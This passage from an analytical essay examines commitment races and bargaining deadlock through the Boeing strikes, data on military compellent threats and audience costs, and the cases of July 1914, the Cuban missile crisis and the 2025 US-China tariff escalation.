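Boeing abandoned its final offer much faster. In 2024, its machinists in the Pacific Northwest wanted a 40 percent raise over three years and the return of a pension plan they had lost a decade earlier. Their union's leaders recommended a contract with a 25 percent raise over four years, but the members rejected it and went on strike on September 13.

| Date in 2024 | Raise over four years | Result |
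|---|---|---|
| September 12 | 25% | 94.6% voted against |
| September 23 | 30%, "best and final" | No vote; Boeing withdrew it in October |
| October 23 | 35% | 64% voted against |
| November 4 | 38% | 59% voted in favor |

Boeing announced the second offer directly to its 33,000 striking workers and said it would expire at the end of September 27. The union's leaders replied that they had not negotiated the offer and could not organize a vote of that size in time. As OPB (2024) reported, they told members that "Boeing does not get to decide when or if you vote". Only the union could call the vote, and Boeing soon gave workers more time.

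The union's position was also hard to abandon, though its leaders had not intended this. They had supported a contract that 94.6 percent of members voted against, so they could not credibly promise that members would accept a slightly better one. Talks with federal mediators failed on September 27. Boeing withdrew its offer after further talks broke down in October, then returned twice with more money.

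The strike lasted 53 days. Boeing put the workers' average salary at $75,608, so the average worker lost about $11,000 in pay, and all the strikers together lost roughly $360 million. Boeing had stopped building its 737, 767 and 777 airliners. The credit rating agency S&P estimated that the strike was costing the company more than $1 billion a month, which implies a total of at least $1.8 billion.

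By holding out, Boeing's workers got a better contract than the company's "best and final" offer. That offer would have raised wages by 12 percent at first and by 6 percent in each of the next three years. The contract they accepted gave them 13, 9, 9 and 7 percent. Someone on the average salary would earn about $18,000 more over four years, plus a signing bonus that was $6,000 larger. The workers did not get their pension plan back.

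Both sides would have been better off signing the November contract in September, but their losses were limited, since the 53-day delay equaled 3.6 percent of the contract's four-year term.

### St. Louis in 2025

The next Boeing strike began similarly but ended differently. About 3,200 workers at the company's military aircraft and weapons plants in the St. Louis area walked out on August 4, 2025, after rejecting a 20 percent raise over four years. Boeing said it might rearrange its offer but would not increase the overall value. The workers voted down further offers in September and October.

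This time Boeing mostly held firm, and it began hiring permanent replacements in September. In mid-November, after about 100 days, the workers accepted a 24 percent raise over five years and a $6,000 signing bonus, up from $5,000 in the original offer. The strike lasted almost twice as long as the 2024 strike, but the average annual raise barely changed.

Boeing's retreat in 2024 may have led the St. Louis workers to expect another. If so, they probably misjudged how much the company's position had changed. The St. Louis strike involved a tenth as many workers as the 2024 strike and did not stop airliner production, so it was easier for Boeing to wait.

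### Changing an offer without admitting it

None of these offers was irrevocable, but a company that has called an offer final needs a way to improve it without appearing to give in. Boeing did this in 2024 by withdrawing its offer. The withdrawal looked like a tougher stance, but it also let the company make a new proposal without revising the "final" one.

A company can also improve its offer without changing the most visible number. Liberation News Service's *GE Has a Better Idea* (1970) reported that the 1970 settlement at GE kept the first-year raise at 20 cents and put the extra money into later years and other benefits. GE could then say it had not changed the first-year raise, even as the unions pointed to the larger total. In St. Louis, extending the contract by a year increased the headline raise but not the annual raise.

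GE had also always said that it would change an offer if new facts showed the offer was wrong, so it could revise one without breaking its own rule. And it could bargain outside the policy when it wanted something badly enough. In 1964 it asked its Schenectady workers to give up piecework, which paid them by output. Wise describes five months of genuine negotiation, during which GE raised its promised investment in the plant from $25 million to $60 million and agreed to phase piecework out. The manager in charge called the result "a victory for everyone".

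These methods work only if the company is willing to use them and the other side doesn't insist on a public surrender. In 1960, the IUE proposed dividing the money in GE's offer differently, without asking for more. GE could have accepted the proposal and presented it as a correction, but it refused, and the strike began four days later.

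## Military threats since 1918 and how often they end in war

Governments also make public demands that are embarrassing to abandon, and when two such demands clash, they can lead to war. Between 1918 and 2001, about four in ten explicit military threats got the threatening state everything it asked for. About one in six international crises since 1945 became a full-scale war, but this figure probably overstates the danger from commitment races, because many of the crises began with an attack rather than a demand.

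### Explicit threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened military force if it refused. Schelling called such threats *compellent* because they aim to make the other side act, unlike deterrent threats, which aim to stop it from acting.

In 87 of the 210 cases (41 percent), the target did everything the challenger demanded. The other 123 include partial concessions, threats that the challenger dropped and threats that it carried out. A threat counts as a failure if the challenger had to take what it wanted by force, as when Iraq refused the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition then drove its army out. Sechser recorded whether the challenger used force and whether at least 100 people on the target's side died, but the article doesn't give totals for either, so it doesn't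 show how many threats led to war.

| | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger mobilized or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger did not | 48 | 13% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40% |
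| Challenger was not a democracy | 145 | 42% |

Threats worked much better when the challenger also moved troops or ships. This fits the idea that a commitment works only if it is visible and costly, though the states that mobilize may be the ones that care most about the outcome.

Stronger challengers did worse, which is more surprising. Sechser suggests that a target has more reason to resist a powerful state, since giving in could invite further demands. Selection could also explain the pattern, because a weak state willing to give way to a strong one may have done so before any explicit threat. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, found that nuclear-armed states succeed no more often than others, and argues that using nuclear weapons would do the challenger too much harm for the threat to be believable. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) is slightly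 more positive and puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

Sechser's list leaves out commitment races in which each state tries to establish a position before the other can. A state that has already seized what it wants only needs the other side to do nothing, so Sechser treats its threats as deterrent. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other to give up their claims, but neither appears in the data as a challenger.

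### Crises that became wars

The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) covers more cases, with 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. The project counts a situation as a crisis if a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely, even if nobody has made a demand. Even with generous matching, Sechser found compellent threats in only 117 of the 435 crises in an earlier version covering 1918 to 2001.

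Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, reports how violent the crises since 1945 became. About one in four passed without violence, and 17 percent became full-scale wars. In the rest, the fighting stopped short of war: it went no further than minor clashes in about a third of all crises, and reached serious clashes in about a quarter. How a crisis began made a large difference:

| First move | Share reaching serious clashes or full-scale war |
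|---|---|
| Violence | 61% |
| Nonviolent military move, such as a mobilization | 19% |
| Verbal, political or economic act | 23% |

These figures imply that about half of the crises began with violence. Crises that began peacefully are a better guide to commitment races, because a surprise attack may lead to war without either side having tried to bind itself to a demand. About a fifth of the crises that began peacefully ended in serious clashes or war. If full-scale wars made up the same share of those outcomes as they did across all crises, 8 or 9 percent of the crises that began peacefully became full-scale wars. The true figure may be lower, because crises that start with an attack are probably more likely to escalate that far.

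In some crises, only one side thought there was a crisis. Using an earlier version of the data, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 of these between 1918 and 1994, roughly a quarter of the total. These can hardly have been commitment races, since one of the governments didn't realize it was in a confrontation.

When leaders believed that their country's existence was at risk, 69 percent of crises reached serious clashes or war, compared with 37 percent of less grave crises. Higher stakes did not, on the whole, make leaders more careful. A government that expects to lose everything by conceding has little reason to concede, like a bargainer whose rival has claimed the entire pie. This differs from the game of chicken, where a worse crash gives both drivers a stronger reason to swerve.

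### How a public threat binds a leader

A leader who threatens force in public may lose political support at home after backing down, because voters may decide that the leader is incompetent or has damaged the country's credibility. This loss of support is an *audience cost*, a revocation cost that a leader can create just by making a speech.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 points by fighting, so war is worth 40 points to each. Both would prefer any division that gives them more than 40. The first state's leader now publicly demands 55 points and would lose 15 points of support at home by accepting less. An offer of 50 is then worth only 35 to that leader, which is worse than war. The second state gives in, because the 45 points it keeps are more than the 40 it expects from war.

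If both leaders have made the same public demand, giving in is worth only 30 points (45 minus 15), so they fight. Before they made those demands, an even split would have suited them both.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down, rise as the confrontation continues. At each moment, a leader can attack, back down or escalate. If the penalty in the example started at zero and rose by 1 point a day, a leader would do better by giving in than by fighting during the first four days. After the fifth day, neither leader would give in. After the tenth, both would prefer war even to an equal split, if both were penalized for retreating to it. Delay in this model increases the penalty for backing down, whereas in the laboratory games where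 both sides could hold out, it shrank the prize.

The side that is visibly locked in first wins, because the other can see that it will fight. If both lock in before they learn which is more determined, they can end up at war. But Fearon also thought that audience costs help leaders avoid mistaken wars. A government that isn't willing to fight has a reason not to let these costs build up, so one that keeps escalating is probably willing to fight, and its opponent can back down in time. Democracies should be especially good at sending this signal because their leaders answer to voters.

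*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) tried to estimate the balance between two opposing effects of audience costs. It found that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start disputes, since it can expect its opponent to back down, but also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it. The second effect was larger, so higher audience costs everywhere would lead to more peace overall.

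Some cases can still be much worse than this average. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) compares how much approval American presidents would lose by backing down and by fighting. Trager and Vavreck concluded that a president can make backing down so politically damaging that even fighting a war the country will not win is the better political choice.

A threat may also make it harder for the leader who receives it to back down. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* that when one state escalates, the other's voters and allies may worry that retreating under pressure will invite more challenges. The simple version of chicken leaves out this effect, because throwing out your steering wheel doesn't affect the other driver's ability to swerve.

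### Whether leaders bind themselves in practice

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. They picked cases with clear threats and an attentive public, which the theory should have explained easily.

Their main reason is that leaders rarely make threats they can't back out of. They cite an earlier study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which searched twentieth-century crises for threats that created a new commitment and found none. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. When they did issue a clear ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already decided to fight. Sechser's data support this, since compellent threats rarely included a deadline.

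Vague threats are easier to retreat from. A leader can argue that the opponent's action fell outside the threat, that a concession on another issue has made force unnecessary, or that a boycott already counts as carrying out the threat. Changed circumstances can also serve as an excuse. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending the fighter aircraft it had feared. General Electric and Boeing found similar ways to improve offers they had called final.

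Even a nuclear threat may commit a leader only loosely, as Dwight Eisenhower showed over Quemoy and Matsu, two island groups off the Chinese coast held by Taiwan's government. He first hedged his threats to defend the islands so that he could win over doubters at home. Later he said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons there "just as you would use a bullet". After protests at home and abroad, he told his advisers in March 1955 that a war over the islands would be undesirable, and sent an admiral to suggest that Taiwan withdraw its troops. China still backed down eventually, even though the American public was plainly divided.

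Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest example of an ultimatum, the threatening side backed down and its public did not punish the leader. When leaders did fear punishment, as John F. Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, the public had usually wanted a tough policy before the leaders made any threat.

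In such cases backing down would hurt the leader, but the leader did not create that penalty to gain an advantage. Two governments under pressure from angry publics can end up in the same deadlock as two that bound themselves on purpose, but slowing down a race to commit could help only the two that bound themselves.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reached similar conclusions from great-power crises in which at least one side was a democracy. He argued that democratic leaders seldom commit themselves in ways that could create audience costs, that their opponents ignore it when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. However, he chose only crises that ended without war, so his sample would exclude any case in which two leaders locked themselves in and then fought. His findings therefore count against the claim that audience costs win crises, but they are much weaker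 evidence on whether audience costs cause wars.

Statistical studies had seemed to support Fearon, because democracies appeared to do better in crises. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) found this evidence weak because the usual datasets contain few successful threats by democracies. In Sechser's list of explicit threats, democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

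Defenders of the theory reply that the strongest audience costs are hard to observe, because a leader who would be ruined by backing down will avoid threats that might fail, and opponents will give in to the threats that remain. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can check what happened to those leaders afterward. Slantchev, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that the theory doesn't specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs, so showing that democracies have no advantage doesn't refute it. He is right about the model's mathematics, but Fearon gave democracies as the main example, so critics had good reason to test whether they have an advantage.

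The dispute over the size of audience costs may not matter much for commitment races, because clashes between two firm commitments should be rare either way. If the costs are small, public threats don't bind either side very tightly, and if they are large, leaders seem to know it and leave themselves a way out. Clashes would be most likely if audience costs are large and leaders misjudge them.

### What voters punish

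Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly assign the leader's behavior. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked people to judge hypothetical leaders who had made a threat and backed down. Respondents disapproved of these leaders under a wide range of conditions, even after Tomz accounted for respondents' views on the policy. They complained about inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence, as the theory predicts.

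Researchers usually compare a leader who threatens and then backs down with one who stays out from the start. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) pointed out that the first leader has not only broken a promise but also threatened to use force. Some people dislike the threat itself, so part of the apparent penalty for inconsistency is a penalty for belligerence. A leader would face that part even after carrying out the threat, so it doesn't make the threat more believable.

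Leaders can also influence how voters see a retreat. In experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, presidents who backed down lost far less approval when they could point to new information that made it sensible. Survey respondents are also told about the broken threat, while real voters may never notice it. Potter and Baum analyzed 35 years of military disputes and found that voters need both widespread, effective media and a strong opposition to learn of a leader's foreign policy failures. Without these, a leader can abandon a threat and lose little support.

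The surveys show that people will punish a leader for backing down when they know about it and hear no excuse. Governments in real crises usually have an excuse ready, so even the leader cannot be sure how large the penalty would be. In Crawford's bargaining model, this kind of uncertainty leads to impasse.

### Two kinds of commitment problem

Political scientists often blame wars on a "commitment problem", usually meaning that one side could not make a believable promise to show restraint later. This is nearly the opposite of a commitment race, in which both sides are bound to threats they would rather not carry out.

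The territorial example can illustrate both. Suppose that neither leader has said anything in public, but the second state will be stronger next year, when its chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 80 percent. War would then be worth 70 points to the second state (80 minus 10), so it would accept nothing less, and the first state could keep at most 30. Fighting now is worth 40 to the first state, so it attacks. Both would prefer a permanent even split, but if the second state promised one today, it would gain by breaking that promise next year.

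| | Unable to promise restraint | Bound to a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Why they fight | The stronger side could demand more later | Both leaders would pay too much for backing down |
| Value of war to each side | 40 | 40 |
| Available agreement | 50 each | 50 each |
| What would help | A way to make promises binding | A way to back down |

The loss is 20 points in either war, and a historian who counted only wars and casualties could not tell them apart. But the remedies conflict, because heavy penalties for breaking a treaty could prevent the first war, while similar penalties attached to public demands caused the second.

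A state in a real crisis may face both problems at once. According to Beardsley and colleagues, escalating quickly makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because the other side begins to doubt that it will stop after winning a concession. Restraint has the opposite effect. This may partly explain why strong challengers do so badly in Sechser's data. Their targets readily believe that they can attack, but have less reason to believe that they will be satisfied. A powerful state could therefore commit firmly and still fail to get what it wants, because its target lacks reassurance.

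### Threats that never became crises, and a war that never happened

Sechser's list captures easy victories better than crisis data does, because it includes threats even when the target gives in immediately. But it still requires an explicit demand, and some of the most effective deterrent threats never have to be stated. Both datasets therefore miss many commitments that worked.

The data are also getting old, since Sechser's list stops in 2001 and the crisis data stop in 2021. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and the most since 1946. If governments have become more willing to fight, the older data may understate how often crises now end in war.

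No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no cases from which to estimate how often their confrontations end in one. Suppose there had been 30 serious confrontations between such states (an invented number). If each had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 30 without one would have been about 4 percent, so a risk that high would be hard to reconcile with the record. At 2 percent each, the chance would have been 55 percent, and at 1 percent, 74 percent. Thirty confrontations without a nuclear war would be too few to tell a risk of 1 percent per confrontation from a risk of 0.01 percent.

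## Three confrontations: July 1914, Cuba 1962 and the 2025 tariff escalation

Crisis statistics show how confrontations ended, but not how hard it was for either side to back down. Backing down was very hard by the end of July 1914, possible but dangerous over Cuba in 1962, and easy in the tariff fight between the United States and China in 2025. These cases show in detail what each government had committed to do, who knew about it and what happened when leaders tried to retreat, although three famous cases can't show how often commitments end in disaster.

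### July 1914: promises, an ultimatum and mobilization

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, which had Russia's support. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. By early August all of them were at war.

| Date | Step | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | Germany promises to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia | The two allies |
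| July 23 | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands | Everyone |
| July 25–26 | Russia starts preparing to mobilize | Germany soon noticed |
| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Everyone |
| July 30 | Russia orders its whole army to mobilize | Everyone by the next day |
| July 31 | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop | Russia |
| August 1 | Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia | Everyone |

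Historians call the German promise a "blank cheque". Mulligan argues in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* that it was vital in encouraging Austria-Hungary's leaders to go to war with Serbia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew that this might lead to a general European war and thought it better to fight one in 1914 than several years later, but on July 5 he did not expect one. The promise emboldened Vienna at once, but because it was secret, it gave Russia no clear warning.

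Austria-Hungary had time to consider its 48-hour ultimatum to Serbia. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, says that the government agreed on the ultimatum on July 7 and had the text essentially ready by July 12, then waited because the French president was about to visit the Russian capital. Its ministers had written demands that they expected Serbia to refuse. Serbia accepted most of them but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal investigation on its territory, and Vienna broke off relations that evening.

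Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, so it was not competing with Serbia for a better settlement. If there was a commitment race, it was between the two alliances, over whether Russia would stand aside.

Russia's ministers met on July 24 and judged that no sovereign state could accept the demands, according to LibreTexts' *The July Crisis*. They decided to ask Vienna for more time and to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, but they also sought permission to mobilize. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, already thought war "unavoidable".

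### Why mobilization was so hard to reverse

To mobilize, an army called up its reservists and moved them to the frontier by rail. Russia's army could then have waited at the border for weeks, but Germany's could not, because its only current war plan sent most of the army through Belgium to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready. The first troops had to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. Each day that Russia mobilized ahead of Germany left Germany one day less to defeat France. Russia could regard mobilization as a threat it might still withdraw, but Germany's generals treated it as the start of the war.

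Several leaders tried to stop or slow down in the last days:

- On July 28, Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's reply and decided that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across its border, and then negotiate. Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation on the night of July 29.
- Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on July 29 and canceled it the same evening after a telegram from Wilhelm. He approved it again the next day. His advisers had argued that mobilizing only part of the army would throw plans for the rest into confusion.
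- On August 1, Wilhelm thought that Britain might keep France out of the war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

Germany's attempt to restrain Vienna failed partly because Moltke was pressing Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia immediately while Bethmann Hollweg was urging restraint. After receiving both messages, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin.

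Moltke may also have exaggerated how rigid the plan was. After the war Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway section, published a book arguing that he could have moved most of the army east within two weeks. Even if Staab was right, Wilhelm had only Moltke's word for what the trains could do.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable", meaning that military plans overwhelmed leaders who would otherwise have reached a deal. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues disagree about Taylor's account. Trachtenberg doubts it, partly because continental leaders made so little effort to reach a deal. Neither Russia nor France thought seriously about how to punish Serbia while preserving its independence, and Germany showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end.

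Trachtenberg explains the delay without assuming that Germany wanted war. In his account, only the danger of war would make anyone compromise, so nobody had much reason to do so until the danger was acute. Unions and firms also tend to settle at the deadline, but they can keep talking if they miss it. In 1914 the last moment for compromise was also when the armies had to start moving.

Dale Copeland thinks this misses what Germany wanted. He argues that its leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to fight. In his view, France and Russia mobilized only because they correctly saw that war was days away, so the order of the mobilizations hardly matters. Stephen Schuker largely agrees, and adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would be hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduces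 the debate, finds their fear more reasonable than Schuker does.

If Copeland is right, July 1914 was not a commitment race, because Germany preferred fighting to any available deal, since Russia could not credibly promise restraint once it was stronger. If Trachtenberg is right, a deal that Germany preferred to fighting may have existed, but the two alliances committed themselves before looking for it.

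Neither account fully fits the events of late July. The kaiser and the chancellor both tried to restrain Vienna, which a German leadership united in wanting a continental war would not have done. But the timetables don't explain why they waited so long. Germany had rejected a British offer to mediate, and *The First World War* reports that Moltke drafted the demand for passage through Belgium on July 26, four days before Russia's general mobilization. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online concludes that war was not inevitable, and that some statesmen sought mediation until the end while others wanted a local war and accepted the risk of a larger one. Stibbe, in *War*, calls the German promise a "conscious risk". Most likely, leaders took the gamble knowingly and the war plans then left them very little time to change their minds.

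They also misjudged the stakes. Machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had strengthened defenders, but Van Evera (1984) shows that Europeans increasingly believed attackers had the advantage and expected wars to be short and decisive. This made moving first look more valuable and a clash look less damaging. The war killed roughly nine million soldiers, and the monarchies of Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia fell before or as it ended.

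### Cuba 1962: a warning that came too late

In the spring of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he had them shipped there in secret. The first ones were already at sea on September 4, when President John F. Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles on the island.

This was close to Schelling's example of crossing letters. Khrushchev's commitment could not deter Kennedy from issuing the warning, because Kennedy didn't know about it, and the warning came too late to affect Khrushchev's original decision. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, later said the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets were not going to be. If so, Kennedy did not expect to have to act on his warning. Khrushchev could still have recalled the ships after September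 4, though, so the crossing does not fully explain the clash.

An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14. Kennedy learned of them two days later and kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. Many of them favored an air strike, as Kennedy did at first. He chose a naval blockade instead, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On October 22 he announced the quarantine on television and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles.

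Kennedy would have found it very hard to abandon the demand, but the quarantine left him choices. Ships needed days to reach the line, and he could decide whether to stop each one. An air strike, by contrast, would have killed Soviet soldiers within minutes. Khrushchev ordered ships carrying weapons to turn back, and the US Navy let a Soviet tanker pass without boarding it. Neither step dealt with the missiles already in Cuba, where Soviet crews were still working on the launch sites. The two sides' positions remained incompatible, and the United States kept preparing to invade.

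### Dangers that neither leader planned

On Saturday, October 27, three incidents could have started the fighting that both leaders were trying to avoid:

- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without asking Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's group had agreed days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the responsible missile site. Kennedy decided to wait.
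- Another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear-armed missiles.
- American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. One member of the crew recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other recollections differ on how close he came to firing.

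Kennedy also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. He might have ordered an invasion believing it would begin as a conventional battle.

### The secret concession

Khrushchev had asked privately on October 26 for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked for the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered a public promise not to invade. Kennedy also said that the missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months as long as the Soviets kept this part secret. On October 28, Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he was withdrawing his missiles.

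Secrecy let Kennedy make a trade that he thought he could not make openly. His public demand had not changed. Khrushchev could say he had protected Cuba from invasion, but he couldn't mention Kennedy's concession, which would have made the bargain look even. When his colleagues removed him from power two years later, Cuba was among their complaints.

The concession may have mattered less than it appears. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that, before Dobrynin's report of the meeting arrived, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues they must retreat. On this account, he decided to retreat because he feared war, and the offer made the retreat easier and faster.

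### How much was luck

The people involved disagreed about how close they had come to war. Kennedy put the chance between one in three and even, according to Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the risk of nuclear war had been small, though much too large for comfort. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck".

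Some of this disagreement comes from treating two risks as one. The chance that Kennedy or Khrushchev would deliberately start a nuclear war was probably low by October 27. Kennedy also had a way to retreat further, though nobody knows whether he would have used it. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed 25 years later that the president had arranged for the United Nations to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Cuba and Turkey if the private offer failed.

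The other risk came from people neither leader could reach in time. If each of the three incidents on October 27 had a 5 percent chance of leading to war (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so was about 14 percent, however determined the two leaders were to avoid it. Acheson was right that luck played a large part, but the leaders reduced how much they needed. Kennedy's restraint after Anderson's death kept one incident from becoming a battle, and the quick settlement left fewer days for another to occur.

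### The tariff escalation of 2025

The United States and China went through a cycle of threats, retaliation and retreat in less than six weeks. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 percent he had added since February. China answered two days later with a 34 percent tariff on American goods. Trump threatened to add another 50 percentage points unless China withdrew its increase, and China refused.

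By April 11 the new tariffs had reached 145 and 125 percent, as FreightWaves' *White House says China trade deal reached after 'productive' talks* reports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026) gives higher figures because it includes older duties:

| | Average US tariff on Chinese goods | Average Chinese tariff on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19% | 21% |
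| March 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| April 2025, peak | 164% | 146% |
| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 36.5% | 31% |

Both governments announced every step, so each knew what the other had done when it committed itself. They clashed because each matched the other's pressure. But the escalation had a limit. Once a tariff has stopped most trade, doubling it does little more harm and so adds little to the threat. When China went to 125 percent, it said it would ignore any further American increases, since American goods could no longer sell in China at those rates.

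Two days of talks in Geneva undid most of this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) reports that on May 12 each side agreed to lower its tariffs by 115 percentage points and keep 10. Because the cuts were equal and took effect together, neither government had to concede first. The two governments canceled 91 of the 115 points and suspended the other 24 for 90 days, so each could say it had kept a threat in reserve. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the arrangement in August.

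China and the United States began threatening each other again in October. On October 9, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from November 1. The two presidents met in South Korea on October 30, and the tariff never took effect. China suspended its new controls for a year, the United States cut an existing tariff from 20 to 10 percent, and both extended the truce.

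### The truce since then

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law behind many of the 2025 tariffs does not authorize the president to impose any tariffs (York and Durante, *Tariff Tracker*). Trump could have used the ruling as an excuse to retreat, but his administration replaced much of the canceled tariff using other laws. American tariffs on Chinese goods fell only from 39 to 34 percent, and a new tariff in July raised them again.

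Negotiators agreed in September to extend the truce while they worked on a broader deal (Law360, *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*). In November, China suspended 24 percentage points of its additional tariff on U.S. goods for another two months and kept the remaining 10 (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

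Six days later, the United States proposed a new tariff of up to 20 percent on most Chinese goods. It could double to 40 percent if Washington decides that China isn't engaging adequately (Chan, 2026, *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back*). China promised "necessary measures" to defend its interests. The truce expires on January 10, 2027.

The proposal is less of an escalation than it appears. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that the 20 percent ceiling matches the rate in the October 2025 arrangement, and that the tariff imposed in July counts toward it. So far the United States is mostly restoring the old terms on a new legal basis, and the proposed tariffs have not taken effect.

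### Why the tariffs were cheap to reverse

Both governments could change their rates by issuing an order, without bringing anyone home or dismantling anything. While the high rates lasted, both governments reduced the damage by exempting some products, and importers who expected a truce could run down their stocks and delay shipments. Because the terms were complicated, each government could also describe a retreat as a success. Trump's aides presented the Geneva agreement as a victory, although China had held out until the United States cut its rates too.

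The same flexibility made the threats less persuasive. China had little reason to give in to a tariff that Trump might withdraw in a month, especially when it could raise its own tariffs to match. In the bargaining experiments where people could back down, clashes were likewise common, but the losses were limited.

Still, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Trade Collapsed in 2025* (2026) says that the year's trade barriers led to the loss of jobs and billions of dollars in trade. The peak tariff rates account for only part of these losses. They lasted about five weeks, so even a complete halt in trade between the two countries would have blocked roughly 9 percent of a year's trade, some of which companies could make up later.

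The tariffs that remained under the truce may do more damage in the long run. In July 2026 the average American tariff rate was nearly twice its 2019 level, and China's was 10 percentage points higher than in March 2025. The two countries had stopped the most expensive part of the fight without settling the dispute, much as employees do when they keep working under an expired contract.

### Time, channels and control

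| | July 1914 | Cuba 1962 | Tariffs 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public demand to war or settlement | 9 days | 6 days | 40 days |
| Did anyone yield in time? | No | Yes | No, but both retreated within weeks |
| Undoing the commitment | Disrupted an army's entire deployment | Easy for ships, humiliating for missiles | Required a new order |
| Private contact | Frequent but contradictory | Letters and a trusted envoy | Little in April, then formal talks |
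| Control over subordinates | The chief of staff undercut the chancellor | Some officers acted without orders | No known breakdown |

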